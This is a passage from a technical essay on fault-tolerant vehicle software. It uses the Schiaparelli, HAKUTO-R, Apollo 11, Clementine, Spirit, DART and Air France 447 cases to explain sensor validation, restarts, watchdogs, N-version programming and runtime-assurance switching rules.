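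The engineers believed the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds. According to a space agency statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), the saturation lasted about one second. The lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so its true rotation reversed several times while the software kept adding the substitute value in one direction. The error reached about 165 degrees, which would have put the lander almost upside down. If the error grew evenly over the second, 15 milliseconds would have produced only about 2.5 degrees. The board thought the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

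The lander was soon hanging almost straight under its parachute, but the software kept the wrong attitude. About a minute later, a radar began to measure the distance to the ground. To convert a slanting distance to a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle from the vertical. In simplified form, a distance of 4,000 metres and an angle of 165 degrees give:

4,000 × cos 165° ≈ −3,860 metres

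So the lander appeared to be nearly 4 kilometres underground. The software detected that the data from the radar and the rotation sensor were inconsistent. After the check had failed for more than 5 seconds, it used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. This was a sensible way to treat the radar, which was working. But the engineers had assumed that any mismatch would come from the radar, so the software did not check whether the attitude was wrong.

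The negative height caused the lander to release its parachute and then switch off its thrusters. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour. The false rotation rate had lasted about a second, but the software used the attitude derived from it for a minute and a half before cutting the thrusters.

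Several simple checks would have exposed the error. The inquiry board recommended checking that the height is not negative and does not change from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence of the error, because a lander that was nearly upside down could not have received them from the surface.

A check would have helped only if the software had an alternative to use when the check failed. Tolker-Nielsen reports the board's view that a landing might still have been possible. The radar could have supplied the lander's tilt in two directions, but the software had no backup mode that used it for this.

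### ispace's first lunar lander

The Japanese company ispace made a similar assumption about which source would be wrong. Its HAKUTO-R lander tried to land in the Moon's Atlas crater in April 2023. The software compared each laser rangefinder reading of the lander's height above the surface with its own estimate. SpaceNews reports that the estimate came from an inertial measurement unit, which tracks the lander's motion, and that the two heights had agreed earlier in the descent.

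When the lander crossed the crater's rim, the measured height jumped by about 3 kilometres because the ground below dropped. According to ispace (2023), the software treated this jump as a sensor failure and blocked the rangefinder's readings from then on. It continued with the inertial estimate alone, and at the end of the planned descent the estimated height was zero while the true height was about 5 kilometres. The drop at the rim accounts for about 3 of those 5 kilometres, and drift in the uncorrected estimate may explain the rest.

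The lander then descended at less than 1 metre per second, a speed meant for just above the ground, while it was still 5 kilometres up. At that speed, landing would have taken well over an hour. The lander ran out of fuel, fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second. In *Moon Monday #129*, Mehta infers that the software kept rejecting the correct readings throughout the slow descent because it had classed the rangefinder as failed.

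Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was meant to protect the lander from a broken sensor. The company had first planned to land on a plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 kilometres would very probably have meant that the sensor was broken. ispace found that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

A map of the heights along that route would have predicted the jump. The later readings could also have shown that the rangefinder was working. If it reports 5,000 metres, then 4,999 and 4,998, while the estimated height falls at the same speed, the difference between the two stays constant. A step in the ground would explain this better than a broken sensor would. Finally, a lander that is still moving downwards cannot be standing on the surface, even if its estimated height is zero.

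These findings come from ispace's analysis of its own flight data, but they fit the outcome well. A fall from 5 kilometres in the Moon's gravity ends at about 127 metres per second (√(2 × 1.62 × 5,000)). According to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, ispace changed the software for its second lander, which also crashed, in 2025.

### Setting a time limit on substitutes

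Each substitute needs a time limit based on how fast its error can grow. For a height, that depends on speed. For a rotation rate that the software adds up into an attitude, it depends on the largest possible error in the rate. Suppose a sensor saturates at 200 degrees per second, and the vehicle may be rotating at up to 200 degrees per second in the opposite direction by the time the flag clears. The substitute can then be wrong by up to 400 degrees per second. If the attitude error must not exceed 5 degrees, the software can use the substitute for at most 12.5 milliseconds.

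Engineers also have to measure how long a substitute value lasts on the real hardware. When accepting Schiaparelli's sensor, nobody measured how long its saturation flag stayed set, and nobody tested the sensor's behaviour in saturation after delivery.

A reading is not trustworthy just because it arrives after a time limit expires. The A330's 1.2-second limit had a sound basis, but the software used whatever reading arrived when the time was up. When a limit expires, the software needs another source for the value or a way to fly without it.

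### Keeping the label on computed values

A result is no better than the data that went into it, so a height computed from a doubtful attitude is doubtful too. Software can enforce this by giving each result the worst status among its inputs. That is not enough for a running sum, which keeps an error after the input has recovered. Schiaparelli's rotation rate was good again after about a second, but the attitude was still wrong by 165 degrees. The label on a sum has to remain until an independent measurement corrects it:

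```cpp
attitude.deg += rate.degPerSec * dt;
if (rate.status != MEASURED) {
    attitude.status = DOUBTFUL;    // a good rate later does not clear this
}
// Only an independent measurement of attitude may clear the status.
```

With such a label, Schiaparelli's software would have had a reason to suspect the attitude when it disagreed with the radar.

Labels can also spread too far. If every brief saturation marks the attitude as doubtful, and every value computed from the attitude inherits the mark, all the vehicle's data may soon be labelled doubtful, and the label no longer helps the software choose. A numerical error estimate is more useful because it distinguishes an attitude that could be wrong by 2 degrees, which is good enough for landing, from one that could be wrong by 165 degrees, which is not.

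### Readmitting a rejected sensor

The A330's software began using a bad sensor again because a timer had run out. On ispace's lander, the software rejected a working sensor for the rest of the flight. In both cases, the decision to use the sensor again should have depended on its readings. Software can keep comparing a rejected sensor's readings with other data without using them for control.

One method is to let the tolerance grow with the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the drone accepts a laser reading if it differs from the estimated height by no more than three times the estimate's uncertainty. The uncertainty starts at 0.5 metres and grows by 0.2 metres for each second without an accepted reading. When the drone drifts over a shed, the measured height drops by 2.5 metres. The tolerance is 1.5 metres at first, so the software rejects the reading. After 1.7 seconds the tolerance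 reaches 2.5 metres, and the software accepts the laser readings again. With a fixed tolerance of 1.5 metres, it would reject them for as long as the drone stayed above the shed.

The weakness of this method is that it eventually accepts almost any reading. A laser that is wrong by 30 metres would be back in use after about 48 seconds. After such a large disagreement, the software should check the sensor's readings against a separate source, such as a barometer or a terrain map, before readmitting it.

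If no such source exists, the vehicle can try to act in a way that is safe under both explanations. Zheng and colleagues describe planners for driverless cars that keep several possibilities open until there is enough evidence to choose between them. Designers increasingly use these planners to deal with other road users, but less often to deal with faults inside the vehicle. ispace's lander descended slowly, which was safe if it was near the ground but used up the fuel it needed if it was still 5 kilometres up.

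Airbus's new rule, which rejects a unit's air data for the rest of the flight, is defensible even though it seems to conflict with re-examining sensors. Two other units remain, and a unit that sends bad data intermittently can look healthy whenever the software checks it. Rejecting a unit does leave fewer backups. When Airbus reviewed how the A330 handled other flight data, the remaining weaknesses it found all involved flights on which one of the three units was already unavailable. Permanent rejection was much more dangerous on HAKUTO-R, which had no second rangefinder.

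Rechecking the data also does not repair the unit that sends them. The unit on the Qantas aircraft produced spikes at a fairly constant rate until someone shut it down, and it worked normally after its power was switched off and on again.

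## Restarting a failed part while the vehicle keeps moving

Switching the faulty Qantas unit off and on again cleared its fault. A moving vehicle can likewise restart a failed part of its software, but only if the failure does not spread to other parts, the restart finishes before the vehicle loses control, and the part restarts from valid data.

### Partitions and the health monitor

On a computer that doesn't isolate its programs from each other, a bug in the drone's camera software can overwrite the tilt estimate or take all the processor's time. Airliners such as the Boeing 777 run many functions on shared computers, so their operating systems put each function in a partition with its own region of memory and share of processor time. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) describes how this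 works under ARINC 653, an industry standard for the interface between an operating system of this kind and its applications.

If a program tries to use memory outside its region, the hardware blocks the attempt and gives control to the operating system. The operating system also gives each partition a fixed time slot in a repeating schedule. Suppose the drone's schedule repeats every 10 milliseconds, with 4 milliseconds for attitude control, 3 for navigation, 2 for the camera and 1 for the radio. If the camera program gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 2 milliseconds, and attitude control still starts on time.

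The camera program also has to restart within its own slots. If startup needs 60 milliseconds of processor time, the restart takes 30 rounds of the schedule, or 300 milliseconds.

The health monitor is the part of the operating system that identifies faults and responds to them. Engineers choose the responses before the flight and write them into a configuration table. ARINC 653 permits several:

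| Response | Possible use on the drone |
|---|---|
| Ignore the fault | One late message to the customer's phone |
| Restart one process | The process that compresses photos hangs |
| Restart the partition | The camera software corrupts its own memory |
| Reset the whole computer | The operating system finds an error in its own data |
| Call a routine written for this system | Attitude control fails, so a backup takes over |

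A partition can restart warm, which usually means keeping some data from before the crash, or cold, which means starting afresh.

Partitions exchange data only through messages. In one of the standard's two modes, each new message overwrites the last, so the final message from a crashed partition stays readable. Unless the navigation software checks the message's age, it may steer around an obstacle that the camera detected ten seconds ago. A bad message can also crash the receiving partition again after every restart, because the barrier between partitions protects the receiver's memory but does not check its input.

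### Supervisors and crash-only software

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, builds recovery into the structure of a program. Its processes share no memory. Programmers write code for the errors they expect and let the process crash on any others, a practice known as "let it crash". A separate process, the supervisor, detects the crash and starts a new copy of the process.

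A supervisor can restart only the failed process or all the processes in its group. Restarting the group makes sense if its members depend on each other's data. For example, if the drone's route planner restarts at waypoint 1 while the steering process is on its way to waypoint 7, the two will work from different waypoints until both restart from the same record. By default, if more than one restart occurs within five seconds, an Erlang supervisor stops its whole group and itself, leaving the supervisor above it to handle the failure.

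Candea and Fox at Stanford University took the idea further in 2003 with crash-only software, which stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery code. Because that code runs at every start, developers are more likely to find its bugs than if it ran only rarely. In a 2004 experiment on an auction website, Candea and colleagues restarted individual components instead of the whole program. This fixed most of the failures that a full restart fixed and was about ten times as fast.

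A telephone exchange can drop one call and a shopper can reload a page, but a flight controller cannot redo a half-second of missed control. These successes therefore show that small restarts work, but not that they are fast enough for a vehicle. Both designs also need important data to be stored outside the process that crashes. In crash-only software, dedicated stores hold the data, and every request has a time limit so that no component waits forever for one that has failed.

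### Saving data that a restart can trust

The Apollo guidance computer, which flew in both the command module and the lunar lander, had a restart procedure of this kind in the 1960s. *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer* (Copps, 1968) explains that the computer's designers assumed a malfunction could destroy the contents of the seven central registers, where the processor kept the numbers it was working on, but that both the fixed program memory and the erasable memory were intact.

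As each program ran, it recorded its latest restart point, a place in the code from which it could safely resume. The computer stored these records twice and compared the copies before using them. It kept them in five independent groups so that one program could advance without waiting for another.

Choosing a restart point is harder than it looks. Suppose a program adds a velocity change of 2 metres per second to a stored velocity of 100. If the computer restarts just after storing 102, the program goes back and adds 2 again, giving 104. A safe program works in three steps:

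1. Store the new velocity, 102, in a second location.
2. Advance the restart point.
3. Copy 102 over the old velocity.

The program can now repeat any step without changing the result. Copps describes early plans for a tool that would run in the simulator and warn of any instruction that changed a location the program had already read.

Modern software often adds a checksum, a number computed from the data, to detect damage to the saved copy. But a checksum cannot show whether the value was correct when it was saved. If Schiaparelli's software had saved its incorrect estimate that the lander was upside down, the checksum would still have matched. Restarting software therefore also needs to compare the saved values with fresh measurements.

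### Apollo 11's program alarms

On 20 July 1969, the lunar lander's computer restarted its software five times during the descent to the Moon. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter that the project's director, George Cherry, sent to NASA two weeks later, gives the sequence:

1. The crew's checklist put the rendezvous radar's switch in a position that fed its angle electronics two signals that were out of step. Two counters tried to follow the meaningless difference, each up to 6,400 times a second.
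2. Each count took 11.72 microseconds of the computer's time. Together they took 12,800 × 11.72 microseconds, or about 15% of every second. The laboratory had made sure that the landing software could tolerate a loss of about 10%.
3. Every 2 seconds, the clock requested a new round of SERVICER, the job that calculated the lander's position and its engine commands. Some rounds were still unfinished when the next began.
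4. Each unfinished job occupied one of eight small blocks of memory, and some jobs also needed one of five larger blocks. When a job requested a block and none was free, the computer displayed alarm 1202 for a small block or 1201 for a larger one.
5. The computer then cleared out all the jobs, including the backlog, and resumed the essential ones from their restart points.
6. It did not resume optional displays that the astronauts had requested, though they could request them again.

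Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, puts the lost time at about 13%, which is still above the tested margin.

The computer could instead have cancelled the waiting job with the lowest priority. Cherry rejected this because a low-priority job might still be crucial. The letter's table supports this argument. SERVICER had the lowest priority number of all the landing jobs, so cancelling by priority could have removed navigation and guidance while preserving the astronauts' displays.

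Restarts worked better against the first two alarms than against the last three. The first two came 316 and 356 seconds into the descent, each about ten seconds after the crew had requested a continuously updated display. The restarts dropped that display, which reduced the load. The other alarms came at 552, 578 and 594 seconds, and the log contains no such request in the nearly three minutes before them. These restarts cleared the backlog but left the load almost unchanged, so the backlog soon returned. Still, the 26 and 16 seconds between these alarms left time for about 13 and 8 rounds of guidance, which was enough to keep the lander on course.

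Cherry wrote that clearing out dispensable work can cure a temporary overload, but called a permanent one "the very dangerous situation". The next version of the software stopped the two counters whenever the radar switch was in the wrong position. Eyles and a colleague, Peter Adler, also proposed starting each round only when the previous one had finished. Under a 3% overload, a round would then take 2.06 seconds instead of 2, and no backlog would form. But engineers would find it harder to verify that the lander stayed stable, because the interval between commands would vary.

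Some people at the time knew how the radar electronics behaved, and many others knew what a 15% loss would do to the landing software. According to the letter, the two groups "never got together on the subject".

### How long a restart may take

While its computer restarts, a drone may be tipping over. Suppose its tilt is wrong by 2 degrees when the software hangs, the error doubles every 0.2 seconds, and the controller cannot recover from more than 30 degrees. After t seconds the error is 2 × 2^(t/0.2), so the time available is:

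t = 0.2 × log₂(30 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.78 seconds

Starting from a tilt of 1 degree instead of 2 adds only 0.2 seconds. Making the drone tip more slowly helps much more. If its tilt doubled every 0.4 seconds instead of every 0.2, the time available would double.

The 0.78 seconds have to cover detecting the hang, rebooting and recovering the attitude. Suppose rebooting takes 0.3 seconds and loading the saved attitude takes 0.02:

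| Time to detect the hang | Total | Tilt error at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 8.6° | The drone can recover |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.82 seconds | 34° | Too late |

The saved attitude is also out of date by the time the software loads it. In the first case it shows an error of 2 degrees when the real one is 8.6, so the controller corrects too little. Saving the rotation rate as well makes the estimate more accurate. The drone was tipping at about 7 degrees per second when the software hung, so after 0.42 seconds the program would estimate 4.9 degrees, which is off by 3.7 degrees instead of 6.6. Ariane 5's units, by contrast, could not easily recalculate attitude after a shutdown.

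### Watchdogs and the loss of Clementine

A basic watchdog checks only that the software sends a signal on time. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes two stricter kinds. A window watchdog also treats a signal that comes too early as a fault, since this can happen when a program skips part of its work. A challenge-response watchdog sends the processor a number and checks that it returns the correct result of a calculation.

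None of them helps if the same fault stops both the processor and the watchdog. The magazine therefore recommends a watchdog on a separate chip, with its own clock and a reliable power supply. Even a separate watchdog can miss a hang in the main program if programmers restart its timer from a clock interrupt, because the interrupt may keep running. It is safer to restart the timer only after every essential task has reported finishing its work.

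The Clementine spacecraft missed its planned flyby of the asteroid Geographos because no such protection worked. On 7 May 1994, after it had finished mapping the Moon, its computer hung with thrusters firing. They fired for about 11 minutes, until the fuel ran out, and left the spacecraft spinning at about 80 revolutions per minute. The software had a time limit for thruster firings, but the hung computer could not enforce it. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the software did not use.

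A watchdog with a timeout of a few seconds would probably have saved most of the fuel, as would a simple circuit that closed the thruster valves unless the computer kept renewing the command. During a restart, the Apollo computer's hardware similarly cleared all output commands, including those to the small thrusters, before the software determined which to restore.

Clearing the outputs is unsafe for some vehicles. It would stop the drone's motors, so the motor controllers should hold their last command for the fraction of a second that a restart takes.

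### From restarting one application to cutting the power

Small restarts are quick and lose little data, but they leave more of the possible causes in place. Designers therefore often arrange restarts as a ladder. LEODOS's *Fault Tolerance*, documentation for a satellite software project, describes one based on NASA's core Flight System:

| Step | What restarts | What survives | When the system uses it |
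|---|---|---|---|
| Application restart | One application | All other applications and the failed one's saved data | The application crashes |
| Processor reset | All the software | Saved data | The same application fails repeatedly, or the watchdog runs out |
| Power-on reset | All the software, from a clean start | No saved data | Processor resets also recur |

The applications communicate through a shared message service, so while one restarts, the others only stop receiving its messages. If an application isn't registered as restartable, the system continues without it. That would suit the drone's camera but not its attitude control. F Prime's standard FATAL handler has no such ladder, so a project that wants one has to add it.

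The steps also have to fit within the time the vehicle has. In Compliance Magazine gives the example of a watchdog with two outputs, one that acts after 100 milliseconds and another that resets the power or communications after 500. The drone with 0.78 seconds would have only 0.28 seconds left after the second output to boot and recover its attitude. On a satellite that drifts slowly, the same steps could take minutes.

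ArduPilot's watchdog goes straight to a processor reset if the software hangs, which a rover on flat ground is much more likely to survive than a multi-rotor drone. According to ArduPilot's *Debugging Watchdog Reset Events*, the log records which task was running. If the log shows that the main loop was waiting for the motion sensor, the processor was almost certainly in an interrupt handler, a short routine that runs when hardware signals the processor.

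### Resetting one core of a shared chip

Many flight computers have chips with two processor cores, and resetting only the failed core seems less disruptive to the vehicle than resetting both. In August 2026, a user called Theo asked on ArduPilot's forum whether resetting one core could do more harm than good. The thread, *STM32H7 ES0445 2.3.1 watchdog reset scope on CubeOrangePlus / H7 targets*, concerns a chip in the CubeOrangePlus, a popular flight controller.

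STMicroelectronics' *STM32H745xI/G, STM32H755xI, STM32H747xI/G, STM32H757xI device errata* (2025), a list of known defects, warns that a watchdog reset of a single core may lock a group of internal connections that other parts of the chip use. The core would then restart but might be unable to reach its memory or devices, so the manufacturer recommends resetting the whole chip instead. In *Window watchdog Reset issue when WW1RSC = 0 in Stm32H747I-Disco* (2025), a developer who had configured a one-core reset reports that the core sometimes failed to boot afterwards and that every reset disturbed the other core's clock settings.

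ArduPilot's watchdog probably resets the whole chip on a CubeOrangePlus. Theo had found the setting for a full reset turned off on one of these boards, and concluded that the watchdog might reset only one core. But the chip has both window watchdogs and an independent watchdog, and *46. Watchdog overview*, a chapter of its reference manual, applies this setting only to the window watchdogs. ArduPilot uses the independent watchdog, which another chapter, *9. Reset and Clock Control (RCC)*, lists among the sources of a full system reset.

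Theo's concern applies to designers who use the window watchdogs, because those reset only one core by default. They should test the reset while both cores are using the shared connections, since a test on an idle chip could miss the defect.

### Restarts that kept the cause

NASA's Spirit rover began restarting over and over on Mars on 21 January 2004. It had accumulated too many files in its flash memory, which keeps data without power. At each start, the software tried to load the file directory into working memory, ran out of space and reset the computer. The files were still there at the next start, so the same failure happened again. The rover restarted more than 60 times and, by staying awake at night, drained its batteries.

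None of the steps in the ladder described above was certain to help, because files in flash memory survive even a loss of power. Engineers broke the loop by commanding the rover to start without the flash memory and keep its files in working memory instead. They could then examine the problem, delete files and finally reformat the flash memory. They had time for this because Spirit was standing on the ground, and it returned to full science work in early February.

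On 15 April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft (unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name) tried to approach another satellite without human control. When its calculated position and speed differed too much from its measurements, the software discarded its estimates and started again from the satellite navigation receiver's readings. But the receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so restarting brought the error back.

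NASA's investigators found that these resets recurred about every three minutes. In that time, a speed error of 0.6 metres per second can throw off the calculated position by 108 metres. DART used up its fuel on unnecessary manoeuvres and bumped into the other satellite at about 1.5 metres per second. Its software could have detected a constant difference by comparing the receiver's speed before and after several resets with the change in measured position.

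### When to stop retrying

Each failed restart makes it less likely that the cause is temporary. Suppose that 90% of crashes have a temporary cause, and that a restart cures 80% of those and none of the others. The first restart then works in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of crashes. The other 28% are made up of 18% with a temporary cause and 10% with a permanent one, so after a failed restart the chance of a temporary cause falls from 90% to 18 ÷ 28, or 64%.

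| Failed restarts so far | Chance that the cause is temporary | Chance that the next restart works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72% |
| 1 | 64% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |

Whether to try again depends on the alternative. Let s be the chance that the next restart works, B the chance that a backup would save the vehicle if it took over now, and d the amount by which another attempt would reduce that chance. Another restart is worthwhile if:

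s + (1 − s)(B − d) > B, which means s > d ÷ (1 − B + d)

With B = 0.95 and d = 0.02, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.07, or about 29%. The drone should try two restarts and then hand over.

The time available may further limit the number of restarts. If the backup needs 0.3 of the 0.78 seconds, 0.48 seconds remain for restarts. That is enough for three attempts of 0.15 seconds each, but only one of 0.42 seconds.

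The chance that a restart will work also depends on the type of error. Gray found that only one of 132 software faults recurred on a retry, which would justify a high starting estimate for mature software with rare timing bugs. The estimate should be very low if the software lacks a test for the code 65,535 and the drone is still above the pond. Apollo's programmers sorted errors in advance by whether they were likely to recur. According to Copps, the computer restarted after an overload, but if an error was likely to recur, it ended the program and prompted the astronaut to choose another.

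To count its restarts, the software needs a counter in memory that a reset does not clear. It also needs to change something at each attempt:

```cpp
void startAfterReset(Saved& saved) {
    saved.restarts++;
    if (saved.restarts == 1)      startNormally(saved);
    else if (saved.restarts == 2) startWithoutSavedFiles();
    else                          startBackup();   // simple controller only
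}
```

A version of the second step could have ended Spirit's reboot loop without help from Earth, but it would not have helped DART, which needed to stop relying on one measurement.

The software should reset the counter to zero only after a long period without faults. If it resets it after one minute, it will treat a fault that returns every three minutes as the first one each time. On Apollo 11, the radar caused both the second and third alarms, which were 196 seconds apart.

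If the vehicle has no backup, the software should keep retrying, because stopping gains nothing unless another attempt would do harm, for example by draining the batteries. It should drop more functions with each attempt, beginning with those that caused the software to crash.

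## Handing control to a simpler backup

The restart routine at the end of the last section hands the drone to a simpler controller when restarts have not helped. Software can decide when such a backup should take over by testing the result of a calculation, comparing several programs with each other, or predicting where the vehicle is heading.

### Recovery blocks

A recovery block runs a program, tests its result and tries a different program if the test fails. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes the steps:

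1. The computer runs the main version. Just before that version first changes a variable that other code relies on, the computer saves the old value.
2. An acceptance test checks the result. A crash or a missed time limit also counts as a failure.
3. After a failure, the computer restores the old values and runs an alternate version.
4. If every version fails, the whole block fails. The larger block that contains it, if there is one, then tries its own alternate.

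In one of the report's examples, a program sorts a list, and the test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed. The test takes little computation but can miss errors. For example, a faulty program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2 would pass.

The quality of the test matters more than the number of alternates. Suppose the main version gives a wrong result once in 10,000 runs and the test misses one wrong result in 100. A wrong result then passes the test once in a million runs. A third version barely changes this figure, because it runs only when the test has already caught an error.

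Restoring variables does not undo a command that has already reached the motors, so a flight controller has to run the test before it sends the command. It also needs time to run the alternate if the main version fails. If the drone repeats its calculation every 2.5 milliseconds, it could allow 1.2 milliseconds for the main version, 0.8 for the alternate and 0.1 for each test, leaving 0.3 spare.

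Recovery blocks don't help if both versions and the test share a mistake, such as a wrong maximum speed in the specification. Melliar-Smith expected most of the faults left in flight software after rigorous testing to be of this kind, and concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make the software reliable enough. The report is more positive about an idea from NASA staff, which is to keep an old, simple and thoroughly checked version as the alternate whenever engineers introduce a new one. The new version might save fuel or give a smoother ride, and if it failed the test, the old one would take over.

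### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Avižienis points out that the same general voting method can work for every task, whereas programmers have to write a new acceptance test for each one. But voting between programs has the same weakness as voting between sensors, because two that agree on a wrong answer outvote the correct one.

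How often that happens depends on whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

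The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight programs failed at once on two tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

Their tables also show how much voting would have helped. The figures below count a group of three as failing whenever at least two of its members fail on the same test:

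| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Average group of three, from the actual failures | 37 |
| Average group of three, if failures were independent | 1 |

The average voting group would therefore have been about 19 times as reliable as the average program, but an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected a factor of more than 600. Eight of the programs, however, failed four times or fewer, so each was more reliable alone than the average group, although nobody could have identified them from the acceptance tests.

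Knight and Leveson's experiment counts against assuming that versions fail independently, but not against using diverse software. They studied one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and wrote that a system with more versions might still reach the required reliability. However, they advised against using the method where lives depend on it until there was more evidence.

In one shared mistake, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. These mistakes did not come from an unclear specification. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared failures.

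The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of a program because language models have made them easy to write. The old experiment is a reason to measure how often these versions fail together before relying on a vote, since programs from a single model could easily share more mistakes than those from 27 students.

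Comparing two versions of a program can reveal a disagreement but not which version is right, so this approach suits systems with a safe state. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnects the slat and flap control, and the crew can still land safely.

### Simplex and the switching rule

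Software often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes Simplex, a design Sha helped develop, which accepts such a command as long as it leaves the vehicle in a state that a simple, trusted controller can handle.

Runtime assurance grew out of Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the parts of a runtime assurance system: a monitor that checks for approaching danger, a backup controller that continuously calculates a safe command, and decision logic that chooses which command reaches the vehicle. The main controller can be complex software, a neural network or a human pilot.

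To decide when to switch, engineers first work out the set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. A vehicle can be outside this set well before it hits anything. The main controller stays in charge only while the vehicle is certain to remain inside the set until the next check.

Suppose a driverless car travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to take effect and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs:

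15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

If the switch comes at 29 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 3 metres per second. Other conditions change the distance considerably:

| Condition | Latest switching distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 30 metres |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 31.5 metres |
| The main controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 33.4 metres |
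| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 45 metres |
| Half the braking force lost, 2.5 m/s² | 52.5 metres |
| Speed of 30 m/s, dry road | 105 metres |

The monitor can apply the rule in a few lines:

```cpp
F32 needed = speed * delay + speed * speed / (2 * braking);
if (gap - speed * checkInterval <= needed) {
    useBackup();
}
```

The software should hand control back only at a larger distance, perhaps 40 metres. Otherwise control could switch between the two controllers several times a second when the distance is near the limit.

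Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the original Simplex design may not work after a physical failure, because the damaged vehicle behaves differently. If the car has lost half its braking force and the monitor still switches at 30 metres, the car hits the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second. This happens because the monitor has the wrong value for `braking`, not because the backup software has a bug.

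*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes a second approach, which avoids calculating the whole set in advance. The computer works out safe paths during the trip and can switch to the latest one at any time. In the car, it would check before each new command that there would still be room to stop afterwards. If not, it would follow the stopping path it had already saved.

The Boeing 777 applies the same principle to two flight controllers. According to Sha, its normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits the secondary one can handle.

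### Curiosity's second landing program

JPL ran both of Curiosity's main computers at once only during the landing. Two copies of the same program would have shared its bugs, so the backup computer ran a simplified version that the team called "second chance". If the primary computer had failed unexpectedly, the backup would have continued the landing with a simpler procedure.

Curiosity's simplified program could not contain bugs from the parts it left out, but it could still have shared a wrong assumption about a sensor or the Martian atmosphere with the main program. It was also designed to take over only if the main computer failed, so it might not have taken over from a computer that kept running with a wrong attitude estimate, as Schiaparelli's did. Curiosity landed without needing the backup, so the mission does not show how well it would have worked.

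### Airbus control laws and Air France 447

On an Airbus A330, the flight control computers convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The rules for doing so are called a control law. When the computers lose data they need, they change to a law that requires less data and gives less protection:

| Law | Effect of pulling the stick back | Protection against a stall |
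|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands an upward curve, within limits | The computers limit the angle of attack, whatever the pilot does |
| Alternate | Commands an upward curve, with fewer limits | A warning and, in some cases, a nose-down push that the pilot can override |
| Direct | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick | A warning only |

Removing a protection is reasonable when the data it relies on may be false, as on Qantas flight 72. But the pilots then have to prevent what the computers prevented before.

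Air France flight 447, an A330, was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft had several speed sensors, but the ice affected them at the same time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted as designed. It rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and the automatic throttle, and switched to a control law with fewer protections.

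The pilot at the controls moved the stick rapidly from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within 10 seconds. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed the pilot's excessive first movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock".

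The handover came while the aircraft was still in nearly level cruise, early enough that a crew could have flown on by keeping roughly the same pitch and thrust while working through the problem. But AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They had to take over the flying, interpret contradictory instruments and manage without the usual stall protection, all at once.

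The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recover. Later, when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilots lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning returned, which made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

A designer who uses people as the backup should therefore include their reaction time and training in the switching rule. In the braking example, a driver who needs 5 seconds to take over would have to receive control at least 97.5 metres before the obstacle, instead of 30.

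### Learned controllers

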